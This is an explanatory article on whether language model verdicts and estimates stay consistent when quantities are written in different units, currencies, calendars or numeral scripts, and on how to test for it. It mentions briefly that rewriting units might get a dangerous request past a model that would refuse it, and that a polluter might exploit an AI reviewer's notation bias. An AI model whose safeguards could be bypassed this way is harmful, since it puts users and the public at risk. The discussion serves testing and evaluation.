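# Do AI judgments stay the same when units, calendars, currencies and numerals change?

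## What does it mean for a judgment not to depend on notation?

A language model is a computer program that answers questions by writing one small piece of text at a time, using patterns learned from a very large amount of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People ask them whether a dose is dangerous, or how likely a bill is to pass before a deadline. Such questions usually contain a quantity or a date, which people can always write in more than one way. A distance can be in kilometres or miles, a date in the Gregorian or the Hijri calendar, a price in dollars or yen, and a number in Western or Devanagari digits. *Notation* means the unit, currency, calendar, numeral script or number format in which someone writes a quantity or date.

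The US Environmental Protection Agency's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2001) set the legal limit for arsenic in drinking water at 0.01 milligrams per litre (mg/L), which is 10 micrograms per litre (µg/L). Suppose a laboratory finds 12 µg/L in a town's supply, and someone asks a language model whether the water is over the limit. They might type 12 µg/L, 0.012 mg/L, 0,012 mg/L with a decimal comma, or १२ µg/L in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. The water is the same each time, so the answer should be yes each time. If they ask how likely the next sample is to be over the limit, the percentages should match too. But if they ask how far over the limit the water is, the digits should change with the unit, because 2 µg/L is 0.002 mg/L.

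Notation can mislead people too. EPA's *Minor Clarification of National Primary Drinking Water Regulation for Arsenic* (2003) added a zero to the limit the agency had set two years earlier, making it 0.010 mg/L, and specified that any result above 0.010 mg/L is a violation. A laboratory that rounds 0.012 mg/L to two decimals gets 0.01, which looks like a pass, though few people would pass a result of 12 µg/L against a limit of 10 µg/L. Notation can indicate precision as well as value, and a careful rewriting has to preserve both.

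### Invariance and equivariance

A *restatement* is the same question with its quantities or dates written in another notation and everything else unchanged. Whether and how the answer should change depends on the kind of answer it is. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) gives the standard mathematical definitions for these cases. Below, x is the question, f is whatever turns a question into an answer (here, the model), and g is the change of notation, so g·x is the restated question.

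*Invariance* means that the answer is identical under a restatement:

f(g·x) = f(x)

A model's judgment is invariant if its yes/no verdict or probability stays the same when the notation changes. Let x be "Is 12 µg/L over a limit of 10 µg/L?" and let g convert micrograms to milligrams. Then g·x is "Is 0.012 mg/L over a limit of 0.010 mg/L?", and an invariant model answers yes to both.

*Equivariance* means that the answer changes exactly as the notation does:

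f(g·x) = g·f(x)

When the answer is itself a quantity, converting the question and then answering has to give the same result as answering and then converting. For example, a runner goes 5 km out and 5 km back and asks for the total, which is 10 km. If the question gives the distances as 3.1 miles out and 3.1 miles back, the answer should be 6.2 miles, and a reply of "10 miles" breaks the rule.

Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which g does nothing to the output. It applies here because "yes" has no unit to convert. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein give the example of a face-recognition program, which should give the same output when the Mona Lisa is turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. They call the full set of versions an *orbit*. The orbit of the arsenic question is every way of writing it, and an invariant model gives the same answer to all of them.

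An invariant judgment can still be wrong. A model that answered "yes" to every question about drinking water would be perfectly invariant and useless. Rounding also complicates the definition slightly. In the mathematics, g always has an exact inverse, but 10 km rounds to 6.2 miles, which converts back to 9.98 km. The difference doesn't matter for planning a run, but it can change the verdict when the question depends on a limit of exactly 10 km.

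It is easy to mix up changing the notation with changing the world. Villar, Hogg and colleagues (2023), in *Towards fully covariant machine learning*, call a symmetry *passive* when it comes only from somebody's choice of how to represent the data, and *active* when it is a regularity that people have to establish by observation. That the fundamental laws of physics work the same way in two different places is active, and an experiment could in principle show otherwise. That water gets no safer when the laboratory reports in milligrams is passive. It is true by definition. (The vocabulary is not settled. They prefer "covariance" for the passive case, and they note that physicists sometimes say "invariant" for the same thing.)

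A change of notation has to be applied to everything relevant. If a water reading is converted to 0.012 but the limit is left as "10" with no unit, the reading appears to be less than 1/800 of the limit. The question has then changed, so a model that gives a different answer has not made a mistake.

For physical units, the rule is quite exact. *Dimensionless machine learning* (Villar, Yao and colleagues, 2022) treats a change of units as a set of multipliers, one for each base unit, that rescale every quantity according to its dimensions. One joule is 1 kg·m²/s². Changing kilograms to grams and metres to centimetres multiplies the number by 1,000 for the mass and by 100² for the length, so 2.9 J becomes 2.9 × 10⁷ g·cm²/s². Another of the paper's examples is a function that calculates a time and an energy from a mass, a length and an acceleration. If the acceleration's number is divided by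 25 and the other two inputs stay the same, the time must come out 5 times as large and the energy 1/25 as large. This is equivalent to measuring time in fifths of a second instead of seconds. The number for any time interval is then multiplied by 5, and the numbers for acceleration and energy are divided by 25 because both have seconds squared in the denominator.

They guarantee this by feeding the learning program only combinations in which the units cancel. For the arsenic question, the obvious combination is the reading divided by the limit, which is 1.2 whether it is calculated as 12/10 or 0.012/0.010. The program receives the same number either way, so its verdict cannot depend on the unit. In *Dimensionally consistent surrogate modelling through dimensional analysis and harmonic expansions*, Tarrus and Gisbert (2026) build the same guarantee into formulas that they fit to physical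 data. They write that a predictor that depends on whether a length is in metres or centimetres "is not physically admissible".

A general-purpose language model is not guaranteed to judge a quantity the same way when the notation changes. It receives the text "12 µg/L" or "0.012 mg/L", and its two answers agree only if training happened to make them agree.

### Units, currencies, calendars and numerals

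Units are the simplest case. NIST's *SP 330*, the guide to the metric system from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the value of a quantity as a number multiplied by a unit. So 25 m/s and 90 km/h are the same speed, and g multiplies the number by 3.6. Temperature is an exception, because "10 °C" converts differently depending on whether it is a reading or a change. A Celsius reading is the kelvin reading minus 273.15, so a temperature of 10 °C is 283.15 K, but a *rise* of 10 °C is a rise of 10 K. Some units are ambiguous even before conversion. EPA also gives its arsenic standard as 10 parts per billion, or ppb, and NIST advises against that abbreviation because its meaning depends on the language. In German, a *Billion* is a million million, a thousand times the English billion.

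Currencies have no fixed conversion factor. $2,000 in compensation is ¥300,000 at 150 yen to the dollar and ¥280,000 at 140. Sums in different currencies are equivalent only at a stated rate on a stated date, so a question that leaves these out cannot be restated exactly in another currency.

Calendars are more complicated still, because their years differ in length. The Gregorian calendar is solar, with a year of 365 or 366 days that keeps pace with the seasons. Islam's Hijri calendar is lunar, with twelve months of 29 or 30 days and a year of 354 or 355 days, so its dates fall about eleven days earlier in the Gregorian calendar each year. Lunisolar calendars, such as the Hebrew and the traditional Chinese, also count months by the Moon but add a thirteenth month every few years to stay aligned with the solar year. Many places use two calendars. *SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) gives the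 examples of Saudi Arabia and China. Both use the Gregorian calendar for official purposes, but Saudi Arabia uses the Hijri calendar for religious observances and China uses its lunisolar calendar for traditional ones.

A date can usually be converted from one calendar to another, with some care. The first of December 2026 is 20 Jumada al-Thani 1448 in the arithmetical version of the Hijri calendar, but the date may be a day off where the month begins with a sighting of the new crescent. The Islamic day also starts at sunset, so by nine that evening it is the 21st. Iran's solar calendar is also called Hijri and has the same starting point, but its date for that day is 10 Azar 1405. An unlabelled "1405" could therefore mean 2026 or 1985. Durations cause more trouble than dates because three Hijri years are about a month shorter than three Gregorian years, so swapping one for the other moves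 a deadline.

Fiscal years cause the same problem even within the Gregorian calendar. The US federal government's fiscal year 2027 runs from 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027. India's fiscal year 2026–27, which Indian companies often shorten to FY27, runs from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2027. "By the end of fiscal 2027" can therefore refer to either end date.

Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, tabulate the digits of 21 scripts, including Devanagari, Thai, Khmer and the Western digits, which they call Hindu-Arabic. Most of these scripts use ten signs and place value, so restating a number only requires swapping each digit for its counterpart. But written Chinese has signs for ten, hundred, thousand and ten thousand, so 3,826,995 becomes 三百八十二万六千九百九十五, literally 382 ten-thousands and then 6,995.

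Even with Western digits, conventions for marking decimals and grouping digits vary. The same number is 922,436.38 in Britain and North America, 922.436,38 across much of Europe and Latin America, 922 436,38 in France and 9,22,436.38 in India, where people count in lakhs (100,000) and crores (10 million). NIST's guide avoids ambiguity by allowing either a point or a comma as the decimal marker and only spaces between groups of digits. Not everyone follows it, so "4.359" can mean a little over four or more than four thousand, depending on the reader.

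### How a number reaches the model

A spreadsheet stores a number separately from the format the user chooses to display it in, but a language model has no such separate store for the numbers in a question. First, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into *tokens*, which are often parts of words or numbers, and looks up each one in a fixed list. The model's input is the sequence of positions in that list.

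A model receives "1,729" and "१७२९" as different sequences. To a computer, the Devanagari १ is no closer to the Western 1 than the letter k is. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, a Western digit or a comma takes one byte and a Devanagari digit takes three, so "1,729" is five bytes long and "१७२९" is twelve. A tokenizer may have a token for a given Devanagari digit, or it may build the digit from bytes. Either way, nothing in the input marks the two strings as the same number, so the model has to learn that from text in which both kinds of digit appear.

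Punctuation also changes how a number is split into tokens. Reddy and colleagues list the splits for several models. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, the number 922,436.38 becomes five tokens: 922, a comma, 436, a point and 38. The Indian form 9,22,436.38 becomes seven, because a comma splits 922 into 9 and 22. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, treats every digit as its own token, and a thin space between groups of digits, which a human reader barely notices, adds three more.

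A model can give the same answer when the tokens differ, as models do with "car" and "automobile." But it has to infer that two notations mean the same thing, and it can fail to.

### Reading errors and judgment shifts

When a model's answer does change under a restatement, there are two quite different things that may have gone wrong.

A *reading error* occurs when the model mistakes the restated quantity or date for a different one. Suppose a German laboratory reports arsenic at 1.250 µg/L, meaning one thousand two hundred and fifty. The model reads the point as a decimal marker, takes the value to be one and a quarter, and judges the water safe. That verdict would be sensible for water with 1.25 µg/L of arsenic, so the model's reasoning about risk may be sound even though it misread the concentration.

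A *judgment shift* occurs when a model reads a restated quantity correctly but judges it differently. Suppose a user in one conversation says their drinking water contains 12 µg/L of a contaminant, and a user in another says 0.012 mg/L. The model converts between the units correctly in both conversations, yet it tells the first user to stop drinking the water and the second that the amount is negligible, perhaps because texts about harmless traces tend to contain numbers like 0.012.

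The distinction matters for the remedy, since a calculator or calendar tool can fix a misread number but won't help a model that read the number correctly. It also matters for testing. Most published tests check whether models read and convert quantities correctly, which detects only reading errors. Comparing verdicts can miss those errors, because a model that misreads 12 µg/L as 1,200 will still call it over the limit. A changed verdict by itself could reflect either kind of failure, or just the variation that models show when they get the identical question twice. Occasionally the change is reasonable, as when a price in yen is a fair clue that Japanese law applies.

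## Should the answer stay the same, and when may it change?

### The case for invariance

Theories of rational choice usually assume invariance, which means that a rational person's choice depends on the options themselves and not on how they are described. The economist Kenneth Arrow, writing in 1982, called this *extensionality*, a term he borrowed from logic. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called it *description invariance*. In 1986 they wrote that it is "so basic that it is tacitly assumed" (quoted in Sher and McKenzie, *Framing Effects and Rationality*), which is why theorists seldom state it as a testable axiom.

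If a model's probabilities change with the unit, someone who can bet against it at those probabilities is sure to profit. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that a river will rise above 5 m and a 40% chance that it will rise above 500 cm. These are the same event, so no single view about the river justifies both numbers. A trader can buy a ticket from the model for 30 cents that pays $1 if the river passes 5 m, and sell the model a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if the river passes 500 cm. The payouts cancel whatever the river does, and the trader keeps 10 cents.

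Fairness is another reason to keep the answer the same. People rarely choose their conventions. A Saudi user who gives a date in the Hijri calendar, or an Indian user who types Devanagari digits, is writing the way people around them write. If they get worse advice for it, they are put at a disadvantage because of where they grew up. Models are already less accurate with the currencies of low-income countries. Users are also unlikely to notice the difference, since each sees only one version of the answer.

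Other people may exploit this inconsistency. If a model judges 0.012 mg/L to be milder than 12 µg/L, a polluter whose reports go to an AI reviewer has a reason to write in milligrams. Changing the units might also get a dangerous request past a model that would otherwise refuse it.

Suppose researchers testing a model's values ask it how much a city should spend to prevent one death. The model answers $2 million when the question is in dollars and the equivalent of $5 million when it is in yen. Neither figure is much use as a measure of how the model values a life, because changing the currency more than doubled the answer.

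These arguments don't all rule out the same failures. The betting argument rules out even a one-point gap between two probabilities, which would hardly matter to most users. For fairness and steering, the direction of the gap matters more, because random variation hurts no particular group, but a consistent bias against one notation hurts the people who use it and helps anyone who wants to exploit it.

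### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

Both companies publish a description of how their models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version in October 2026. That version rests on five values: care, human agency, honesty and transparency, minimizing harm, and being faithful to what people intend. Consistency across different wordings is not among them. Honesty probably comes closest, since it includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

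OpenAI also added a subsection called "consider context carefully", on how the model should use conversations, memories and other contextual evidence to understand what people want. A user's currency or calendar is arguably such evidence, in which case the guidance leaves some room for notation to affect an answer.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mostly by Askell and Carlsmith, has several relevant passages on honesty, fairness and consistency, though none mentions units, currencies or calendars. Claude should be "calibrated", expressing neither more nor less confidence than it has, so a model that gives both 30% and 40% for the same event has misstated its confidence at least once. Claude should also not mistake a request for a harmful one because of "superficial features". Equal and fair treatment of all individuals is one of the values it has to weigh.

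Askell and Carlsmith directly discuss only other kinds of consistency. They want Claude's character to stay the same in creative and technical work, and its behaviour to stay the same whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. The constitution arguably supports equivariance more firmly than invariance. Claude should respect users' unstated standards, such as not switching to another programming language, and answering in miles when someone asks in miles is similar. Invariance follows only if one reads it into the constitution's broader aims.

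### What a choice of notation can reveal

The best argument against strict invariance comes from the same research on human choice. A *framing effect* occurs when two equivalent descriptions lead people to different decisions. For example, people rate ground beef labeled "75% lean" more highly than the same beef labeled "25% fat". For decades, most psychologists took such results as evidence of irrationality.

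Sher and McKenzie point out that the choice of description can carry information. Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018) illustrate this with a 500 ml glass that holds 250 ml of water. People tend to call it "half full" if it started empty and "half empty" if it started full, so a listener who hears "half empty" can guess that the glass started full. Similarly, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the explanation that "75% lean" implies that ground beef is usually less lean than that. A shopper who draws this inference has a reason to rate the beef higher.

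The formal argument is a short application of Bayes' rule. Let A and B be two equivalent ways of putting something, and let C be some background fact that matters to the decision. Then:

odds(C, after hearing A) = odds(C) × P(A | C) / P(A | not C)

If speakers are more likely to say A when C is true, the last ratio is greater than 1, so hearing A makes C more likely. If B is the only alternative, hearing B makes C less likely.

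The currency in a question can be evidence of where the user lives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the people who ask a model about refunds live in Japan, and that 90% of them write prices in yen, compared with 1% of everyone else. The odds that a user lives in Japan start at 1 to 9. A price in yen multiplies them by 90, to 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. After a price in dollars, the probability is about 1%. Giving both users the same answer would ignore good evidence about which country's law applies.

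Sher and McKenzie argue that it can be rational to respond differently to two logically equivalent statements, A and B, even though anything that follows from one also follows from the other. Their reason is that the listener learns that *a speaker said A*, which is not equivalent to a speaker having said B. The same is true of a language model, which gets text from someone and has to work out the fact from it.

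The format of a number can also be evidence. A witness who says that a car was doing 100 km/h is probably estimating. If a tester converts this to 62.14 mph, it sounds like a reading from a radar gun, and a model deciding how far to trust the witness might reasonably trust the second version more because of precision that the tester added by accident. Rounding to 60 mph would still sound like an estimate, but it would lower the stated speed by about 2 mph.

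Sher and McKenzie (2006) therefore propose a different standard. Two descriptions are *information equivalent* when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. Rationality requires the same decision only when descriptions are equivalent in this stronger sense. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* also rejects description invariance as a general norm of rational behaviour. *On glasses half full or half empty* treats the dispute as first of all about interpretation, because we must know how the chooser understood the options before we can judge whether the choice was rational.

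This doesn't justify every framing effect. Sher and McKenzie consider the evidence for leaked information strong when a description concerns a single attribute, like the fat in beef, but less clear for choices between a gamble and a sure thing. A recent replication, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, suggests that missing details in the descriptions don't fully explain the effect in those choices.

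A sensible compromise is to let a language model use what it infers from notation, as long as it states the inference. Suppose a user writes, "A shop won't refund my ¥30,000 jacket. Do I have a right to my money back?" The model can answer under Japanese law if it says it is assuming the shop is in Japan. The user may live in Chicago and have bought the jacket from a Japanese website, and can then correct an assumption they might not notice if it were left unstated.

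A model's stated reason may not be its real one. One check that does not rely on the stated reason is to add the missing fact to both versions of the question. If both versions include that the user lives in Osaka and bought the jacket there, the currency adds no information about the country, so any difference that came from guessing the country should disappear. If the yen and dollar versions still get different answers at a stated exchange rate, the currency is affecting the judgment in some other way.

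An inference about the user must be sound and relevant to the question, as well as openly stated. If a model openly assumed that a user who pays in rupees can't afford a lawyer, the assumption would still be a crude stereotype.

Who chose the notation also matters. Leong (2018) compared ordinary cooperative communication with communication between competitors. Competing speakers stopped choosing descriptions in the usual informative way, and listeners stopped reading anything into those choices. A model reviewing a polluter's report should probably also read nothing into the choice of milligrams, because that choice is weak evidence of anything except what the polluter wants the reviewer to think.

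### Restatements that change the question

Some apparent restatements change the question, so the right answer may change too. For example, people turn 18 sooner in the Hijri calendar, where a year averages about 354.37 days. Eighteen Hijri years come to 6,379 days, or about 17 Gregorian years and 5.6 months. If the minimum age for signing a contract is 18, someone born on 1 March 2009 who wants to sign on 1 December 2026 is too young by the Gregorian calendar, at 17 years and nine months, but old enough by the Hijri calendar, at 18 years and about three and a half months.

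If a researcher converts the birth date and the signing date to the Hijri calendar but leaves "18 years" as it was, the model may change its verdict because it counted in Hijri years. The researcher could then record a failure without noticing that the question had changed. To keep the question the same, the researcher would have to specify 18 *Gregorian* years or convert the threshold too, to about 18 years and 6.6 months in the Hijri calendar.

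Fiscal years also move deadlines. The US government's fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September 2026, three months before the calendar year. Suppose a bill is pending at the end of June 2026 and has a 10% chance of passing in each month that it remains pending. Its chance of passing is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, by the end of fiscal 2026 and 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, by the end of calendar 2026. A forecaster who gives the same probability for both deadlines has probably overlooked that one of them uses the fiscal year.

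Rounding can also change the correct answer for values close to a limit. If an airline gives its baggage limit as 23 kg, or 50 lb, it has set two slightly different limits, because 23 kg is 50.7 lb. A bag that weighs 50.5 lb (22.9 kg) is over the limit in pounds but under it in kilograms. A model that rejects the bag in pounds and accepts it in kilograms has applied each limit correctly.

### Averages in reciprocal units

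All the unit conversions so far multiply by a constant and, for temperature, also add a constant. Fuel economy is more awkward to convert. Americans measure it in miles per gallon, where higher is better, but it can also be measured in gallons per 100 miles, where lower is better. Converting between the two means dividing 100 by the number.

Suppose a car is equally likely to get 20 or 40 miles per gallon. The mean is 30. In gallons per 100 miles, the same two possibilities are 5 and 2.5, with a mean of 3.75. Converting that back gives 100/3.75, or about 26.7 miles per gallon.

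Averaging miles per gallon and averaging gallons per mile can give different results, and both are correct: the first applies when cars burn equal amounts of fuel, the second when they drive equal distances. Suppose one car gets 20 miles per gallon and another gets 40. If each burns one gallon, they cover 60 miles on two gallons, which is 30 miles per gallon. If each drives 100 miles, they burn 7.5 gallons over 200 miles, which is about 26.7 miles per gallon. The same thing happens with exchange rates. If the rate is equally likely to be 100 or 150 yen to the dollar, the average is 125, but averaging the dollar value of a yen gives a rate of 120.

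Averaging before or after a conversion generally gives the same result only when the conversion follows a straight line, as with kilometres to miles or Celsius to Fahrenheit. Converting miles per gallon to gallons per 100 miles does not, so a model that answers "30 miles per gallon" to one version and "3.75 gallons per 100 miles" to the other breaks the equivariance rule even though both means are correct.

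Medians don't have this problem. The median is the value with at least half of the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it. A conversion that always goes up, or always goes down, keeps the possibilities in order or exactly reverses them, so whatever was in the middle stays there. Take three equally likely values of 20, 25 and 40 miles per gallon. They become 5, 4 and 2.5 gallons per 100 miles. The median is 25 in the first list and 4 in the second, and these are the same fuel economy. The means are 28.3 miles per gallon and 3.83 gallons per 100 miles, which converts to 26.1. (With only two values, as in the first example, anything between them counts as a median. The usual habit of taking the midpoint brings the problem back, because the midpoint is a mean.)

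Statisticians run into the same difficulty when they compare methods of estimation. *Random Variables aren't Random* (Vos, 2025) starts from the requirement that inference should not depend on units of measurement. Two standard measures of a method's quality, bias (how far off it is on average) and mean squared error, meet this requirement when kilometres are converted to miles, but not when kilometres per litre are converted to litres per kilometre. In that case, a method that is unbiased in one unit is biased in the other, and the ranking of two methods can reverse.

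Even which of two guesses is closer can depend on the unit. Suppose a car gets 20 miles per gallon, and two people guess 15 and 26. The guess of 15 is closer, because it is off by 5 and the other is off by 6. In gallons per 100 miles, the true value is 5 and the guesses are 6.67 and 3.85, so the guess of 26 is closer. Anyone who scores a model's numerical estimates in two such units has to decide in advance which scale to use for measuring error.

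### Probabilities when little is known

The problem is harder when a question gives only a range. Suppose a car does between 20 and 40 miles per gallon, and the question is how likely it is to do better than 30. With no other information, a natural answer is 50%, which comes from spreading the probability evenly over the range. Restated in gallons per 100 miles, the range is 2.5 to 5 and the question is how likely the car is to use less than 3.33. An even spread over that range gives 33%. The answer should stay the same because it is a probability, and the event and the information are the same in both versions.

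Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with edges up to 2 cm long, and asked how probable it is that the next cube has an edge of 1 cm or less. If all edge lengths are equally likely, the answer is 1/2. A cube with a 1 cm edge has faces of 1 cm², and the largest possible face is 4 cm², so if all face areas are equally likely, the answer is 1/4. If all volumes up to the maximum of 8 cm³ are equally likely, it is 1/8. Van Fraassen concluded that treating all possibilities as equally likely cannot settle a probability by itself, because the answer depends on how the possibilities are described.

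The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought that invariance could solve the problem it had created. If a question doesn't specify a scale, Jaynes argued, the starting probabilities (the *prior*) should not depend on one. For a positive quantity x, this means that multiplying every value by a constant c must leave the prior's form unchanged:

p(x) = c · p(c·x)

The solution is a density proportional to 1/x, which spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of x. Taking a reciprocal or a power only flips or stretches the logarithm, so the spread stays even when miles per gallon are converted to gallons per 100 miles, or edge lengths to volumes. For the car, the chance of beating 30 miles per gallon is 41.5% in both units.

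The argument depends on whether anyone is entitled to assume that kind of ignorance. The density 1/x cannot be used for the original factory because edges there can be arbitrarily close to zero, which makes the density's total infinite. It also fails if a restatement adds a constant, as converting Celsius to kelvin does. Jaynes's method can be applied only if we already know which changes of description make no difference, and van Fraassen doubted that we do.

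Language models can often avoid the dispute. A model has a good deal of information about real cars, and whatever distribution it assigns to their fuel economy implies a single probability of beating 30 miles per gallon, regardless of notation. When the model has only the range to go on, invariance requires it to use the same prior in every notation but doesn't determine which prior that should be. A model that spreads probability evenly over the numbers in the question will fail this requirement.

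### A rule for sorting restatements

These cases suggest a rule with three steps:

1. Write out both versions with every quantity, date and limit in one notation and at full precision, and specify what any average is an average of. If the two versions differ, they are different questions, and the answer *must* follow the difference wherever it matters. An answer that is itself a quantity must also change its digits to match the notation.
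2. If the versions agree, ask whether the choice of notation gives good evidence about something relevant that the question leaves out. If it does, the answer *may* change, as long as the model states what it has inferred and the change disappears once the question supplies the missing fact.
3. In every other case, the answer *should not* change.

At 90 rupees to the dollar, changing "$50" to "₹50" in the question "Is $50 too much for a haircut?" lowers the price to about 56 cents, so a model that still judges the haircut expensive has misread the price. The correct conversion is ₹4,500. With that price, the model may assume that the barber is in India, where it is a lot for a haircut, and should state that assumption. If the $50 and ₹4,500 versions both place the barber in Mumbai, the answer should be the same.

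## How is dependence on notation measured?

Many judgments have no answer key. For example, nobody can look up the correct rating, from 1 to 10, for the risk of drinking water with 8 µg/L of arsenic for a year. But a tester can still check whether the model gives the same rating when the concentration is written as 0.008 mg/L.

Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) traces it to a 1998 report by T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu, and illustrates it with squaring. Few people know the square of 3,847, but it must equal the square of −3,847, so a program that gives different answers for the two has a bug.

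Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the general rule as an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here x₁ is the source question, x₂ is the follow-up question that the tester makes from it, and f is the model. If the relation Rᵢ holds between the questions, Rₒ must hold between the answers f(x₁) and f(x₂). In a test of notation, Rᵢ means that x₂ restates x₁ in different notation. Rₒ means that a verdict stays the same (invariance) or that a quantity converts to match the new notation (equivariance).

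One test goes like this:

1. The tester writes a source question: "Our well water contains 8 µg/L of arsenic. Is it safe to drink every day? Answer yes or no."
2. A program converts the quantity to 0.008 mg/L and leaves every other word alone.
3. The tester puts the two questions to the model in separate conversations, so that it can't copy its first answer.
4. A program compares the answers. "Yes" and "no" is a failure, whichever of them is right. "Yes" and "yes" is a pass, even if the water is unsafe.

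Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests of this kind on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, which date from 2023 and 2024, using 36 relations such as "a paraphrase should not change the answer". The models failed 18% of the tests, but when the researchers checked a sample of the failures by hand, only about 62% were real faults. In the others, the follow-up question had often changed too much, as when a program misspelled "capital" as "apitpul". This problem is easier to avoid with units, because arithmetic can show whether two quantities are equal. The researchers' catalogue of 191 relations from earlier papers includes changes of numeric magnitude and precision, but neither is among the 36 they ran.

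In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) applied the method to notation. The test set has 3,600 arithmetic word problems, with restatements that use fractions, percentages, scientific notation, number words or smaller units. In one of them, a carpenter cuts 11 boards of 330 centimetres each, and the total must be given in metres, which is 36.3. Mistral Small 4, a 2026 model, correctly calculated 3630 centimetres but gave its final answer as "3630 meters".

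### Flips, shifts and noise

For yes/no verdicts, the basic measure is the *flip rate*, the share of question pairs on which the verdict differs between the two notations. For ratings and probabilities, it is the *mean shift*, the average of the second answer minus the first. A mean shift of zero can hide large changes in both directions, so it helps to report the average size of the changes too. (With probabilities, a tester can also calculate what a trader would win by betting against the model's two answers.)

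Neither measure allows for the model's own inconsistency. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently. A setting called *temperature* controls the randomness, and turning it down to zero helps but doesn't guarantee the same answer. Atta-Duncan repeated ten prompts at zero temperature, and Mistral Small 4 changed one of its ten answers. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), identical runs at a temperature of 0.7 reached an agreement of 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten human annotators working from reworded instructions reached 0.80.

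The remedy is to measure the noise and subtract it:

excess flip rate = flip rate − repeat disagreement

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) used this subtraction to study how rewording the instructions affects 25 *AI judges*, language models that people use to grade text. When judging whether a statement was true, Claude Haiku gave the same verdict 95.6% of the time when the instructions were reworded and 100% of the time when they weren't, so rewording lowered agreement by 4.4 percentage points. When Haiku rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, rewording lowered agreement by 20.6 points.

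Here is how the calculation would go for notation, with invented numbers. A tester asks a model 200 questions about contaminants in water, each of them twice in µg/L and twice in mg/L. The first answers in each notation come out like this:

| | "Unsafe" in mg/L | "Safe" in mg/L |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" in µg/L | 96 | 24 |
| "Safe" in µg/L | 6 | 74 |

The verdict flips on 24 + 6 = 30 questions, a flip rate of 15%. When the questions are repeated in the same unit, the verdict changes on 8 questions in µg/L and 12 in mg/L, an average of 5%. The excess flip rate is therefore 15% − 5% = 10 percentage points.

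Of the 30 flips, 24 are unsafe only in µg/L and 6 only in mg/L, so the model calls the water unsafe 120 times in µg/L and 102 times in mg/L. To see whether chance could explain this difference, the tester can use *McNemar's test*, which ignores the 170 questions where the verdicts agree. If notation made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 is about 0.0014, so chance is a poor explanation.

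McNemar's test detects only whether answers flip more often in one direction than the other. If the flips had split 15 to 15, it would have found no difference, although the flip rate would still have been three times the repeat disagreement. To test whether flips exceed repeat disagreement, the tester can draw 200 questions at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, recalculate the excess, and do this a few thousand times to see how much it varies. Bellibatlu and colleagues resampled this way 2,000 times, drawing whole items instead of single answers because several answers about one item are not independent evidence. For the same reason, ten versions of one arsenic question should count as closer to one question than to ten.

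A little algebra shows a weakness of the excess flip rate. Suppose that, on a given question, the model says "unsafe" with probability p in one notation and q in the other, independently each time. The two notations then disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Repeats disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) in the first notation and 2q(1 − q) in the second. Subtracting the average of those two leaves:

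excess = (p − q)²

If the model goes from never saying "unsafe" to always saying it, the excess is 1. If it goes from 50% to 70%, the excess is only 0.04, even though the notation moved the verdict by 20 points. (The tester also has to repeat both versions. With repeats of the first alone, the excess works out at (q − p)(1 − 2p), which is zero whenever p is 50%, whatever q is.)

So a low excess from a noisy model is not evidence of stability. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash in the *JudgeSense* data gave the same coherence rating 62.8% of the time across wordings and 63.0% of the time on repeats. The difference is almost zero because the model's ratings already varied so much on repeats. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret any result where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. For a noisy model, it's better to ask each version of the question many times, estimate p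 and q, and compare them directly.

The flip rate also has to be compared with a baseline, because changing "12 µg/L" to "0.012 mg/L" alters the text, and a model may be just as sensitive to any other edit. In *Compared to What?* (2026), 14 effects of changing a detail in the prompt were statistically significant against the model's own repeats, but 12 of them were not significant against a baseline of paraphrases. The two tests also used different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole drop. For notation, the matching baseline is a paraphrase that keeps "12 µg/L". If the paraphrase flips as many verdicts as the change of unit does, the model has a general problem with wording. That would change the explanation for the flips, but users could still get the wrong advice.

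### Separating reading errors from judgment shifts

The tester can check whether a flip is a reading error or a judgment shift by asking the model to convert the quantity back. In a new conversation, the model gets the mg/L version, but the question at the end is now "What is this concentration in µg/L?" The tester then keeps only the questions on which the model reads both versions correctly and recalculates all the results.

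In the invented example, suppose the model passes this check on 170 of the 200 questions, and those 170 include only 15 of the 30 flips. The flip rate falls to 8.8%. If repeat disagreement on those questions is 4.1%, the excess is 4.7 points, less than half the original excess. Suppose the flips now split 11 to 4. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. Reading errors would then account for much of the original result, and the evidence for a judgment shift would be weak, though 15 flips are too few to detect a modest lean.

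The read-back has to happen in a separate conversation. If the model converts the quantity before judging it, the conversion may remove the difference the tester is trying to measure.

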